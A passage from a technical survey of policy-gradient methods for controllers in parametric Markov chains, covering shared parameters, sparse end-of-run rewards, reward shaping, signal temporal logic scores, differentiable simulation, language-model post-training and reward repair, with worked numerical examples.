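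The requirement is about failure from the starting state, and for that the theorem is false when rows share parameters. It needs the independence condition from the previous case. One could still defend the theorem by reading "optimal" weakly, because Pathak and colleagues rank one controller above another only if it is safer from at least one state and no less safe from any. Raising $x$ always makes the controller safer after a left and less safe after a right, so no value of $x$ ranks above any other. Every value is then optimal in this sense, even $x=4/9$, where the controller fails more than half the time. The search procedure that Pathak and colleagues implemented is for chains without sharing, so the counterexample doesn't undermine their grid results.

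The repair rule can also fail where there is no trap. Suppose the robot that catches a ball in one of two places can't tell which place it is in, so it stays put with probability $\tfrac12+x$ in both. (The paper draws this robot as an example of a shared parameter but doesn't try to repair it.) When the robot starts in place 2 and the ball in place 1, the failure probability is $1/(2-2x)$. Lowering $x$ from 0 to −0.4 would cut it from 0.5 to 0.357. But this would also raise the failure probability of the reverse position from 0.5 to 0.643, so the rule forbids it. Gradient descent doesn't have this restriction and lowers $x$ directly to −0.4.

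A gradient, by contrast, allows a gain in one row to offset a loss in another, because it adds up the effects of all the rows, each weighted by how often a run visits the state. In the two-step task at $x=0.1$, the start contributes −0.62, the state after a left contributes $0.1\cdot 1$, and the state after a right contributes $0.9\cdot(-0.8)$. These sum to −1.24, the slope of $f$. The trade-off here is correct for small changes, but following it still leads the wrong way.

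### Parametric Markov chains

The general model for these controllers is the parametric Markov chain. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) allow any polynomial in the parameters as a transition probability, as long as the chosen values keep every probability between 0 and 1 and each state's transition probabilities add up to 1.

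An older model, the interval Markov chain, gives each transition probability a range and lets it vary independently within that range. Junges and colleagues consider this too pessimistic in many cases. If a coin's bias is unknown, an interval model allows the bias to change with the memory of whoever is tossing the coin. Using a single parameter for the bias rules this out. Their example is a method by Knuth and Yao that simulates a six-sided die with repeated coin tosses. A fair coin gives each number with probability 1/6. If two unfair coins that land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.7 are tossed alternately, the probability of a "two" drops to 1/10. Each coin's bias is a parameter shared by several states, and one can ask how unfair the coins may be before a "two" becomes too rare.

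In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the controller receives an observation at each step, and several states may produce the same observation. Junges and colleagues cite a proof that finding a POMDP controller that has a fixed amount of memory and meets a reachability bound is equivalent to finding parameter values for a parametric chain.

Mathematicians call a ratio of two polynomials a *rational function*. To see why reachability probabilities always take this form, remove the intermediate states one at a time. When state $s$ goes, each route from $a$ to $b$ through $s$ becomes part of a direct transition:

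$$P'(a,b) = P(a,b) + \frac{P(a,s)\,P(s,b)}{1-P(s,s)}.$$

The division accounts for runs that stay at $s$ for any number of steps before leaving. At the end only the start and the final states remain, and the probability of the transition from the start to the target is the reachability probability. Every step uses only addition, multiplication and division, so the result is a rational function. For the robot that drives with probability $q$ and otherwise creeps, the denominator of the reachability probability is $1-P(s,s) = 1-0.6(1-q) = 0.4+0.6q$. No run of the two-step task returns to an earlier state, so no division is needed and $f$ is a polynomial.

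*On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) adds that the number of terms in the function can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. It also states that the function is continuous as long as no transition probability becomes 0, but may jump when one does. For example, a robot that creeps with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise waits will reach the charger with probability 0.95 for every positive $\varepsilon$, but with probability 0 when $\varepsilon=0$.

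### How hard it is to find good parameters

Junges and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether a parametric chain has parameter values for which it reaches the target with probability at least $\lambda$. They prove that this problem is complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, which is the problem of deciding whether real numbers exist that satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities, for example whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. Completeness means that one can translate either problem into the other in polynomial time (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*). An efficient method for one would therefore give an efficient method for the other.

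The class of problems one can express this way contains NP, which includes well-known hard puzzles of scheduling and logic. It lies within PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps enormous time. Schaefer and colleagues say the class could still turn out to equal NP, though researchers usually consider that unlikely.

If the controller could choose an action separately for each state, the best reachability probability would be computable in polynomial time. The problem is much harder when states must share a choice. The result also makes it unlikely that any local search can avoid all poor optima quickly, because a polynomial-time method that always found suitable parameters when they exist would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

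This result concerns the worst case as the number of parameters grows. For any fixed number of parameters, the problem for chains is solvable in polynomial time, and the two-step task, with its one parameter, can be solved with a line of calculus. For strict bounds ("more than $\lambda$"), Junges and colleagues prove only that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The value of $\lambda$ makes little difference. Winkler and colleagues show how to turn a bound of 1/2 into any other by adding one step at the beginning. For a bound of 0.95, the new step goes directly to the target with probability 0.9 and enters the original chain with probability 0.1, so the original bound of 0.5 becomes $0.9+0.1\cdot 0.5=0.95$.

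Practical methods therefore look for local optima instead of global ones. *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017) presents a method that can compute a local minimum of a cost function, but showing that this minimum is global requires knowledge of the particular application.

### Exact gradients from linear equations

A formula with exponentially many terms isn't something a program can write down and differentiate. Heck and colleagues compute the slope at one point without it. They differentiate the averaging equations themselves. For a reachability probability $x_s$ and a parameter $p$, the product rule gives

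$$\partial_p x_s = \sum_{s'} \Big(\partial_p P(s,s')\; x_{s'} + P(s,s')\;\partial_p x_{s'}\Big).$$

The first term in the bracket is the effect of $p$ on the next move, and the second is its effect on everything after that move. Once the current parameter values are filled in, these are linear equations with numeric coefficients. The program first solves one system for all the $x_s$, then another for each parameter, with one equation per state.

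In the two-step task at $x=0.1$, the success probability is 0.1 after a left and 0.72 after a right, with slopes of 1 and −0.8. At the start the equation gives

$$(0.1-0.72) + \big(0.1\cdot 1 + 0.9\cdot(-0.8)\big) = -0.62-0.62 = -1.24,$$

as before. This number has no sampling error, unlike the estimates that a learner makes from its own runs. It describes the slope perfectly and still leads to the worse end.

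Heck and colleagues built the method into the model checker Storm and compared several ways of using the gradient:

- Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope. Momentum and Nesterov's method also carry over part of the previous steps.
- RMSProp, Adam and RAdam, all popular in machine learning, adapt the step size for each parameter.
- Sign variants of the plain, momentum and Nesterov methods ignore the size of the slope and use only its direction.

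They also compared ways to keep the parameters within their limits. The simplest, which moves any parameter that exceeds its limit back to that limit, worked best. Among the descent methods, momentum with signs usually performed best.

The test models were POMDPs and Bayesian networks with roughly a hundred to almost 30,000 parameters. One mid-sized maze had 5,340 states and 2,624 parameters. Each search had two hours to find parameter values that met a bound. Momentum with signs was always faster than particle swarm optimization, which samples many candidate solutions at once. It was also faster than a convex optimization method on most models, often by a factor of ten or more, but slower on a rock-sampling benchmark. On the largest maze, with 61,000 states and 29,749 parameters, every gradient run timed out. Heck and colleagues plot the methods' running times against each other but don't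 give success rates.

To handle local optima, their program restarts from a random point whenever the search converges without meeting the bound. They chose a fairly large step size of 0.1 and accept that a search may jump over an optimum, because they only need some solution that meets the bound. The first search starts with every parameter at 0.5 plus one millionth, since a search that starts at exactly 0.5 could get stuck. In the two-step task this would happen if choosing right twice also succeeded with certainty, because the slope at 0.5 would then be 0.

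The speed results are convincing, but they show little about how often local optima cause trouble. Many of the models have what Heck and colleagues call "easy parameters", whose best value is at one of their limits. They say this typically, though not always, indicates a slope that has the same sign everywhere. The two-step task is an exception, because its best value is at a limit but its slope changes sign. A bigger problem is how the bounds were chosen. Where the literature gave no optimum, Heck and colleagues ran gradient descent several times and based the bound on the best result. On those models, the experiment can't reveal a better solution that gradient descent always misses. They also don't report how many restarts the searches needed.

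### Why neural network policies share parameters too

A table with a separate entry for every state is impossible for most realistic systems. *Policy learning for time-bounded reachability in Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem for population models, such as models of an epidemic's spread, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model. It represents the policy by smooth functions over the whole state space, each a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves. Changing one weight changes the policy in every state near the centre of its curve. The method searches for the weights by gradient ascent on the probability of reaching the goal in time. The paper describes the result as a local maximum, which gives a lower bound on the best possible probability.

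A neural network policy shares parameters even more widely. It computes the action probabilities in every state from the same weights, so an update based on one state generally changes the behaviour in many others. This sharing is often useful, because what the learner finds out in one state carries over to similar ones, but it also means the row-by-row argument from the repair loop no longer applies.

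A network that receives identical inputs in two states must give identical action probabilities in both, whatever its size. Sharing weights alone does not impose this limit. A large network that receives the history as input could learn to go left after a left and right after a right, so the best policy would at least be available. DeWeese and Qu (2026) summarize the theoretical guarantees in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*. Policy gradient finds the optimum if the policy is unrestricted and the starting states cover the model well enough. For restricted policies, earlier proofs rely on assumptions that typically rule out poor local optima.

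### Looking several steps ahead

DeWeese and Qu attribute the trap to how a policy samples its actions. Suppose a policy that always goes right is changed to go left with a tiny probability $d$ at each step. Runs with one left have a probability of about $d$, and runs with two have a probability of about $d^2$. The squared term vanishes in the derivative at $d=0$, so the gradient reflects only what happens when the policy deviates once and then goes right again, and in the two-step task a single deviation always fails.

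The example comes from earlier work by Bhandari and Russo and has two states. Moving between the states costs 2, staying in the left state costs 1, and staying in the right state is free. The policy picks "right" with the same probability $\theta$ in both states. The discount factor is 0.8, and 60% of runs start in the left state. Always choosing left ($\theta=0$) costs 5.4 on average and always choosing right ($\theta=1$) costs 1.2, but $\theta=0$ is a local optimum. From the left state, moving right for one step and then returning costs 6.8, while staying costs 5.

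The remedy is to have the policy keep its choice for several steps. In *k-step policy gradient*, the learner draws a complete deterministic policy, follows it for $k$ steps, and then draws again. A trip to the right that lasts $k$ steps has a cost of $2+6\cdot 0.8^k$, which is 5.84 for $k=2$ and 5.07 for $k=3$. At $k=3$ the cost is still slightly more than 5, but the lower cost of runs that start on the right outweighs the difference, so the trap disappears. In the two-step task, $k=2$ covers the whole run, so the objective becomes $x+0.8(1-x) = 0.8+0.2x$, a straight line with its maximum at the better end, $x=1$.

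DeWeese and Qu prove that this works in general if $k$ is large enough. At every point where the search can come to rest, a deterministic policy drawn from the result has an expected cost that exceeds the best deterministic policy's by at most

$$\frac{8\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. The bound shrinks quickly with $k$ but starts very high. In the two-state example it falls below 1 only at $k=20$, although three steps were enough to remove the trap. With a discount factor of 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the learner would need a $k$ of more than 660 to bring it below 1. Without discounting the bound is infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover the plain reachability probability.

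The proof compares the result only with deterministic policies, but a controller that can't tell its states apart may need to randomize. Suppose the two-step task succeeded only if the controller went left once and right once, in either order. Tossing a coin at each step would then succeed half the time, while both deterministic policies would always fail, so a guarantee of coming close to the better of those two would not ensure any success.

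The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent every probability distribution over the permitted deterministic policies. With ten possible observations and four actions, there are more than a million such policies. DeWeese and Qu prove that the error from stopping early shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates. This result doesn't count the work in each update, so it doesn't contradict the hardness of the general problem. They suggest using estimates of the policy's value to keep the calculation manageable, and have tested the method only on small simulated examples.

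*Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of lookahead. Ordinary policy gradient rates an action by what happens if the current policy takes over immediately afterwards. This method rates it by what happens if the best possible actions follow for $m$ more steps first. The paper proves that the set of policies at which the search can get stuck never grows as $m$ increases, and that only optimal policies remain when $m$ is unlimited. Whether some finite $m$ is always enough is an open question.

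Koren and colleagues tested their method on a ladder of five states with a reward only for going right at the top. A policy that starts at the bottom and always goes left has a gradient of exactly zero. Lookahead found the reward with $m=4$ but not with smaller $m$. On a ten-by-ten grid with two traps near the starting corner, ordinary policy gradient learned to stay in the corner, while lookahead found the goal. On randomly generated models, where every state is easy to reach, the two did about equally well. The computation for a lookahead grows only linearly with $m$, but it requires the model's transition probabilities. Koren and colleagues leave a sample-based version for neural networks to future work.

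This method deals with states that the current policy never visits. The two-step controller with one bit of memory can have such states if nothing keeps $x$ above 0. If it always goes right, it never learns what to do after a left, and it stays at 0.8. With $m=1$, a first left is rated 1 because the best second action is another left, so the search moves away from always going right.

But the method updates each state separately, and a controller without memory can't do that. Suppose we add up the method's updates for the three states that share $x$. At the start, left is now better than right by $1-0.8=0.2$. The other two states contribute $x$ and $-0.8(1-x)$, as in the ordinary gradient. The sum is $1.8x-0.6$, which is negative for every $x$ below 1/3. Lookahead has shrunk the range of starting points that lead to the worse end from $x<0.444$ to $x<0.333$. A larger $m$ doesn't shrink it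 further, because the task has only two steps.

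## A long task rewarded only at the end

A robot has to carry out a procedure of 20 steps. Each step is a state with two actions: the right one leads to the next state, and the wrong one ends the run in failure. After the right action in the 20th state, the run succeeds and earns a reward of 1. There is no other reward. The controller can tell the states apart and has a separate parameter in each, the probability $p_i$ of the right action in state $i$. Its expected reward is therefore its probability of success,

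$$f = p_1\,p_2\cdots p_{20}.$$

Policy gradient can fail on this task even though the reward matches the requirement exactly and no two states share a parameter. The gradient always points in the right direction, but it can be far too small to use.

### How small the slope is

If the robot chooses at random, every $p_i$ is 1/2 and the robot succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $p_i$ is the product of the other 19 probabilities, $2^{-19} \approx 0.0000019$. This product has two parts:

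$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i} = (p_1\cdots p_{i-1})\,(p_{i+1}\cdots p_{20}).$$

The first bracket is the probability of reaching state $i$, and the second is the probability of success from the next state. For state 10, these probabilities are 1/512 and 1/1,024. A better action in state 10 matters only in runs that reach it and then make no mistake in the last ten states.

Gradient ascent with exact derivatives eventually solves the task, but with a step size of 1 it takes about 14,600 updates. About 96% of those updates raise the probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6, at which point the robot still succeeds only once in 27,000 runs.

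As long as every $p_i$ is positive, raising any of them raises the success probability $f$, so the only local optimum is the perfect policy. Now suppose that only $p_3$ and $p_{11}$ are 0. The derivative with respect to each $p_i$ is the product of the other 19 probabilities, at least one of which is 0, so all 20 derivatives are 0. Gradient ascent stops there, with a success probability of 0, although a perfect policy exists. Raising $p_3$ and $p_{11}$ slightly at the same time would make success possible, so this point isn't a local optimum, but no change in a single state helps.

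The repair loop from the first case would easily fix a robot that chooses at random. In each state, the right action leads somewhere safer than the wrong one, so one batch of 20 repairs would raise every $p_i$ to its upper limit. The gradient, however, multiplies each difference in safety by the probability that a run reaches that state.

### What 10,000 runs contain

A learner without a model estimates the gradient from its own runs. In a batch of 10,000 random runs, the expected number of successes is 0.0095. About 99 batches in 100 contain no success, so every reward is 0 and the estimate is exactly 0 in every state. In the remaining batch, one successful run gives an estimate of 0.0002 for each state, about a hundred times the true slope. The estimates are right on average, but the learner needs roughly a million runs to get one success.

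This part is easy when the model is known. The sign variants of gradient ascent that Heck and colleagues tested use only the sign of the slope, so with exact derivatives and a step of 0.1 they would go from 1/2 to 1 in five updates. Maximizing the logarithm of $f$ would also work, because its slope in each state is $1/p_i$, which starts at 2. A learner that has seen only failures can't use either method because it can't estimate the sign of the slope or the logarithm of $f$.

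The chain isn't hard for every learner. A robot that remembers which action ended its last run can try the other one next time. Each failure then reveals the correct action in one state, so the robot succeeds after at most 20 failures. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about a similar chain. It notes that exploration algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX, which seek out unfamiliar states, need only a polynomial number of samples, and that its hardness result applies only to methods that look for a policy with a small gradient.

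That result concerns a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If a policy gives the useful action a probability below 1/4 in every state, its gradient has size at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so curvature also provides little information for leaving the flat region. The constants in the proof are loose, and the result covers the gradient only for $H$ above about 560. At $H=600$, the gradient is below $10^{-71}$, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the best possible.

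### Runs that start in every state

The gradient is small because few runs reach the states where the learner could improve. Agarwal and colleagues measure this with the *distribution mismatch coefficient* $D$. For each state, they divide the fraction of time that the best policy spends there by the probability that a training run starts there, and $D$ is the largest of these ratios. On the chain, $D$ is infinite if every run starts in state 1 and finite if runs can start in any state.

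For an unrestricted policy with one parameter per state and action, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value after at most about

$$\frac{64\,\gamma\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\;D^2$$

updates, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The formula rules out poor stopping points, but it is useless for predicting training time. With 20 states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it allows 16 trillion updates even when $D$ is 1, its lowest possible value.

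*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) reaches the same conclusion by comparing policy gradient with policy iteration. A policy with zero gradient in every permitted direction is optimal if the starting states cover the model, improving a permitted policy always gives another permitted policy, and each one-step improvement problem has no poor stopping points. Unrestricted policies meet these conditions. The two-state example with a shared parameter contains an optimal policy but fails the second condition, because the best improvement may be to go left in one state and right in the other, which the shared parameter rules out.

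We can now work the chain again with runs that start in a random state. The objective becomes the average success probability over the 20 starting points,

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_k\,p_{k+1}\cdots p_{20}.$$

At $p_i=1/2$ the probability of success is about 0.05, so 10,000 runs contain about 500 successes, half of them from runs that start in the last state. The slope is 0.1 for state 20, 0.05 for state 19 and 0.025 for state 18, and keeps halving towards the start of the chain. Gradient ascent therefore learns the last action first. Once $p_{20}$ is high, the slope for state 19 grows, and gradient ascent learns the remaining actions from last to first. With a step size of 1, all 20 probabilities reach 1 in fewer than 40 updates, compared with 14,600 before.

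The new objective differs from the probability in the requirement, because the real robot always starts in state 1. This is harmless with an unrestricted policy, since one policy is best from every state, but it can do harm when parameters are shared. For example, in the task of going left twice or right twice, "always right" would become the best policy if more than a fifth of the runs started after a first right.

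Bhandari and Russo assume a simulator that can start a run anywhere, but a physical robot often can't begin at step 17 without completing the first 16. They also show that a small cost along the way can turn a flat stretch into a local optimum. In their chain, the leftmost state costs 1 per step, the rightmost costs 0, and every state between them costs 2. If all runs start on the left, a policy that always moves left is a local optimum, because any small change toward moving right adds cost and almost never gets the run to the rightmost state.

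Learning can be slow even with wide coverage. On the five-state ladder where policy gradient had a slope of zero, Koren and colleagues found that it reached the optimum once runs started in every state, but progress was slow at first. In another of their models, a state next to the start can lead either to a reward of 1 or to a penalty of 10, and the initial policy chooses the penalty. Policy gradient first learned to avoid that state, and turned towards it only after learning the right action there. Lookahead moved towards it at once, lost reward for a few updates, and reached the best policy sooner.

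*Natural policy gradient*, a variant that rescales the update, removes the effect of visit frequency. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates, regardless of the number of states or the mismatch coefficient. For the settings above, the bound is 8,000 updates instead of 16 trillion. But the rescaling requires an estimate of how good each action is in each state. On the chain, only one random run in 524,288 reaches state 20, so a learner that relies on samples will almost never see the reward it needs to make that estimate.

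### Rewards for progress

A designer who can't choose the starting states can add rewards along the way. *Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, does so without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first and last. If the potential is 0 wherever a run ends, every run from a given start gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies can't change.

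If state $i$ on the chain has potential $(i-1)/20$ and there is no discounting, each right action gives a reward of 1/20. A wrong action in state $i$ gives a reward of $-(i-1)/20$, which cancels the reward accumulated so far. The total is still 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one.

The shaping also leaves the slope at 0.0000019, because every policy has the same expected total as before. A policy gradient estimate that credits each action with the reward of the whole run is still 0 in 99 batches out of 100. Crediting actions only with later rewards makes the estimates from failed runs non-zero, but the average over all runs is the same tiny slope.

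Shaping helps learners that don't wait for the end of the run. An *actor-critic* method keeps an estimate of each state's value, called the critic, and judges an action by its immediate reward plus the change in this estimate. If the critic starts at 0 everywhere, a right action scores +0.05 in the first run, and a wrong action in state 10 scores −0.45. The potential acts as a first guess at the state values, and the benefit depends on how good the guess is.

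It's tempting to pay 1/20 for each right action and skip the deduction for failure. The expected total is then

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_1\,p_2\cdots p_k,$$

which is the objective for random starting states with the order reversed. The slope is now largest for state 1, and gradient ascent again needs fewer than 40 updates. On this chain, the perfect policy is still the best. But suppose the robot could also step back to the previous state for free. It could then earn 1/20 again each time it moved forward, and going back and forth forever would pay more than finishing. With the potential, stepping back costs exactly what stepping forward earns.

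Subgoals are a coarser kind of progress reward. If the designer divides the chain into four stages of five states and rewards each completed stage, about 312 of 10,000 random runs complete the first one. TGPO, a 2025 method, gives each subgoal its own time limit. A limit that doesn't suit the task can make the requirement impossible to meet. The robot from the introduction can reach its charger with probability 0.95 if it always creeps, but with a limit of two moves, the best policy (creep once, then drive) reaches it with probability 0.92, which is too low to meet the requirement.

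### Scores for near misses

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) resembles LTL, but its formulas describe real-valued measurements and can include time limits. Each formula gives a run a graded score, usually called *robustness*, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For a condition such as $x>5$, the score is the margin $x-5$. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" the highest.

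*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, by Li, Ma and Belta, gives an example in a closely related logic. It scores the run 11, 6, 7 against the formula "eventually between 5 and 10". The three positions have margins of −1, 1 and 2, so the run scores 2, the largest of the three.

Such a score distinguishes one failure from another. If $x$ is the number of right actions so far, the chain's task is "eventually $x\ge 20$", and a run with three right actions scores −17. At $p_i=1/2$, the expected score is about −19, and its slope with respect to $p_1$ is about 2. The score is the progress reward multiplied by 20 and shifted.

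Highest and lowest values are awkward for gradient methods, because only one moment of the run determines the score. Li and colleagues therefore replace the maximum of $n$ numbers with

$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_i},$$

and treat the minimum in the same way. For −1, 1 and 2 this gives 2.35 at $\beta=1$ and 2.00001 at $\beta=9$. Their algorithm samples some runs, moves each one a short distance in the direction that raises its smoothed score, and then shifts the policy towards the improved runs.

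The experiments used a simulated vehicle, with 40 runs of 200 steps per update. The vehicle learned to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle after about 30 updates, and to visit three goals in order after about 50. On the first task, REPS, an established method that used the unsmoothed score as its reward, did about as well as the new method. On the second, the new method learned faster than REPS and found a better policy.

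Li and colleagues compared the methods by the original, unsmoothed score. This was sensible because smoothing can raise the maximum by as much as $(\log n)/\beta$, or 0.59 for 200 steps and $\beta=9$. A run that stays at $x=4.5$ for all 200 steps violates "eventually $x>5$", but its smoothed score is about +0.09.

The expected score also doesn't show how likely a policy is to satisfy the formula. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.1. A second policy satisfies it in only 30% of runs, with a margin of 2, and misses by 0.5 in the rest. The expected scores are 0.1 and $0.3\cdot 2-0.7\cdot 0.5=0.25$, so a learner that maximizes the score will choose the policy that usually fails. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximize the probability of satisfaction and keep the expected score only as an extra measurement.

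They also object that the score depends on the history of the run. Adding recent states to the current one solves this for short time limits, but long ones require too many variables to manage. They instead use an automaton as memory, an approach that belongs to the next case. In their simulations, the automaton led to both higher satisfaction rates and higher scores than rewards based on the score.

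### Gradients from the simulator

Some physics simulators, called *differentiable simulators*, can compute how a small change in an action changes everything that follows. If the reward is also smooth, a learner can use such a simulator to get the reward's slope from a single run. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, make rewards for LTL formulas smooth. They also want to avoid hand-made progress rewards, because a poorly designed one can change the task and misdirect exploration.

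The new method starts with an automaton that tracks how much of the formula a run has satisfied. Normally a condition such as $x>20$ is either true or false, and the automaton is in exactly one state. The new method replaces the condition's truth value with a probability, $1/(1+e^{-(x-20)})$, which is 0.5 at $x=20$ and 0.73 one metre further on. The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, one for each state it might be in. At each step the program updates the list by multiplication and addition. The reward grows with the total probability of the accepting states, and every part of the calculation has a derivative.

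In a parking example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at a constant rate and must stop between 10 and 20 metres ahead, before the grass. Any rate between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared works. The ordinary reward is almost flat over most braking rates and jumps at the two limits of that range. The smoothed reward climbs gradually near each limit but is still nearly flat elsewhere. Noise in an ordinary sampled estimate of the slope can lead the learner away from the solution in these flat regions, and the simulator's more accurate slopes matter most there.

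The experiments compared SHAC and AHAC, which use the simulator's gradients, with PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms that don't. Each robot had to complete a short sequence of goals while staying within safety limits. The total reward lies between 0 and 1 and stands in for the probability of satisfying the formula. Each algorithm trained five times for 100 million steps.

| Robot | SHAC and AHAC | PPO | SAC |
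|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | one run learned nothing useful | no run learned anything useful |
| Hopper (one leg) | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | needed all 100 million steps | one run got stuck |
| Cheetah (two legs) | above 0.9 | settled on a poorer policy | got stuck in poor optima |
| Ant (four legs) | near the best, quickly | settled on a poorer policy | settled on a poorer policy |

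Neither smoothed rewards nor the simulator's gradients were enough alone. Bozkurt and colleagues saw no difference between ordinary and smoothed rewards for PPO and SAC, which can't use the gradients. SHAC and AHAC, which can, did much worse when given ordinary rewards, mostly scoring below PPO and SAC and finding no reasonable policy for the cheetah or the ant. All four algorithms scored above 0.9 on simplified formulas, so the original tasks were hard because of their formulas, not the robots' mechanics.

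The proof that the smoothed reward stays close to the original is less convincing. A single wrong condition in the formula can be enough to move the automaton, but the proof's bound assumes that an error requires every condition to be wrong at once, so it gets tighter as conditions are added. Small probabilities also add up over time. If a car stands 7 metres short of the grass for 1,000 steps, the probability that it is past the edge is only 0.0009 at each step, but the probability that it has crossed at some point is 0.6. Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that correctness requires probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 beyond some distance, and rely on numerical rounding to produce them.

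The method can't help on the 20-state chain. Each action is either right or wrong, so it can't be varied slightly to compute a derivative, and no measured quantity moves gradually toward success.

### Language models graded on the final answer

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems often gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If a solution took 20 steps and any mistake made the final answer wrong, the task would have the same structure as the chain. The base model (the model before this training) would determine the starting probabilities. Real models can correct their own mistakes, so the figures below are only rough.

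| Probability of each right step | Probability of a correct answer | Chance that 64 answers include a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.006% |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 99.98% |

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat a complete answer as a single action in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They point out that with rewards of 0 and 1, the estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. They measure a model's *coverage* by the average number of answers it has to generate before a best one appears, so a lower number is better. In the table, this number ranges from about a million to 8.

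Huang and colleagues prove that training can make coverage far worse than it was in the base model, even while the average reward rises. They construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six answers on average to produce the best one. Gradient ascent with exact derivatives then makes that answer so improbable that recovery takes exponentially many updates. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the base model, doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy has little effect until the model has moved a long way.

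Average reward can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a model gives the best answer (reward 1) with probability 0.1, a decent answer (reward 0.9) with probability 0.7, and a worthless one with probability 0.2. The gradient is weighted towards answers that are already common, so after one update of step size 1 the probability of the decent answer rises to 0.741 and that of the best answer falls to 0.097. The average reward still rises, from 0.73 to 0.76.

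This example requires partial credit. With a single problem and a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. The theorem of Huang and colleagues also uses a single problem, so it doesn't apply when the final answer earns only 0 or 1. With that kind of reward, the danger is that the base model is almost never right to begin with. If the model trains on many problems with shared weights, it could still get better at some and lose its few successes on others.

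As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose penalizing distance from a recent version of the model instead of the base model, and updating that reference regularly. A strong penalty then keeps the model close to its starting point in each round of training, but over many rounds it can move as far as necessary. They prove that this method reaches a nearly optimal policy with a number of samples and updates that depends on the base model's coverage. The proof covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. The method also can't make up for a weak base model, because one that is right once in a million answers still has to generate about a million of them before it gets its first reward.

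## Turning a rule about whole runs into rewards for states

In the cases so far, the designer already had a reward that matched the requirement. Often, though, a designer has only some recordings of good behaviour and a rule that applies to a whole run, such as "never hit the van in front". *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) turns these into a reward for each state. Its method, *Reward Repair*, has trouble with rules that depend on earlier events and with runs that ended well only by luck. An automaton that runs alongside the environment solves the first problem but not the second.

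### From recordings to a corrected reward

The method begins with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from recorded behaviour to a reward that would explain it. A list of features $f(s)$ describes each state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta\cdot f(s)$. The method assumes that a run $U$ occurs with probability

$$P(U) = \frac1Z\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \theta\cdot f(s_i)\Big)\prod_i P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i),$$

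where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Other things being equal, runs with more total reward are exponentially more likely. The program chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded runs most probable.

The next step lowers the probability of runs that break a rule. Let $\varphi_l(U)$ be 1 if the run satisfies rule $l$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\lambda_l$ be the importance of that rule. The new probabilities are

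$$Q(U) = \frac{1}{Z'}\,P(U)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_l \lambda_l\,\big(1-\varphi_l(U)\big)\Big).$$

With $\lambda=3$, a run that breaks the rule keeps about 5% of its weight. If half of all runs broke the rule before the reweighting, 4.7% do afterwards.

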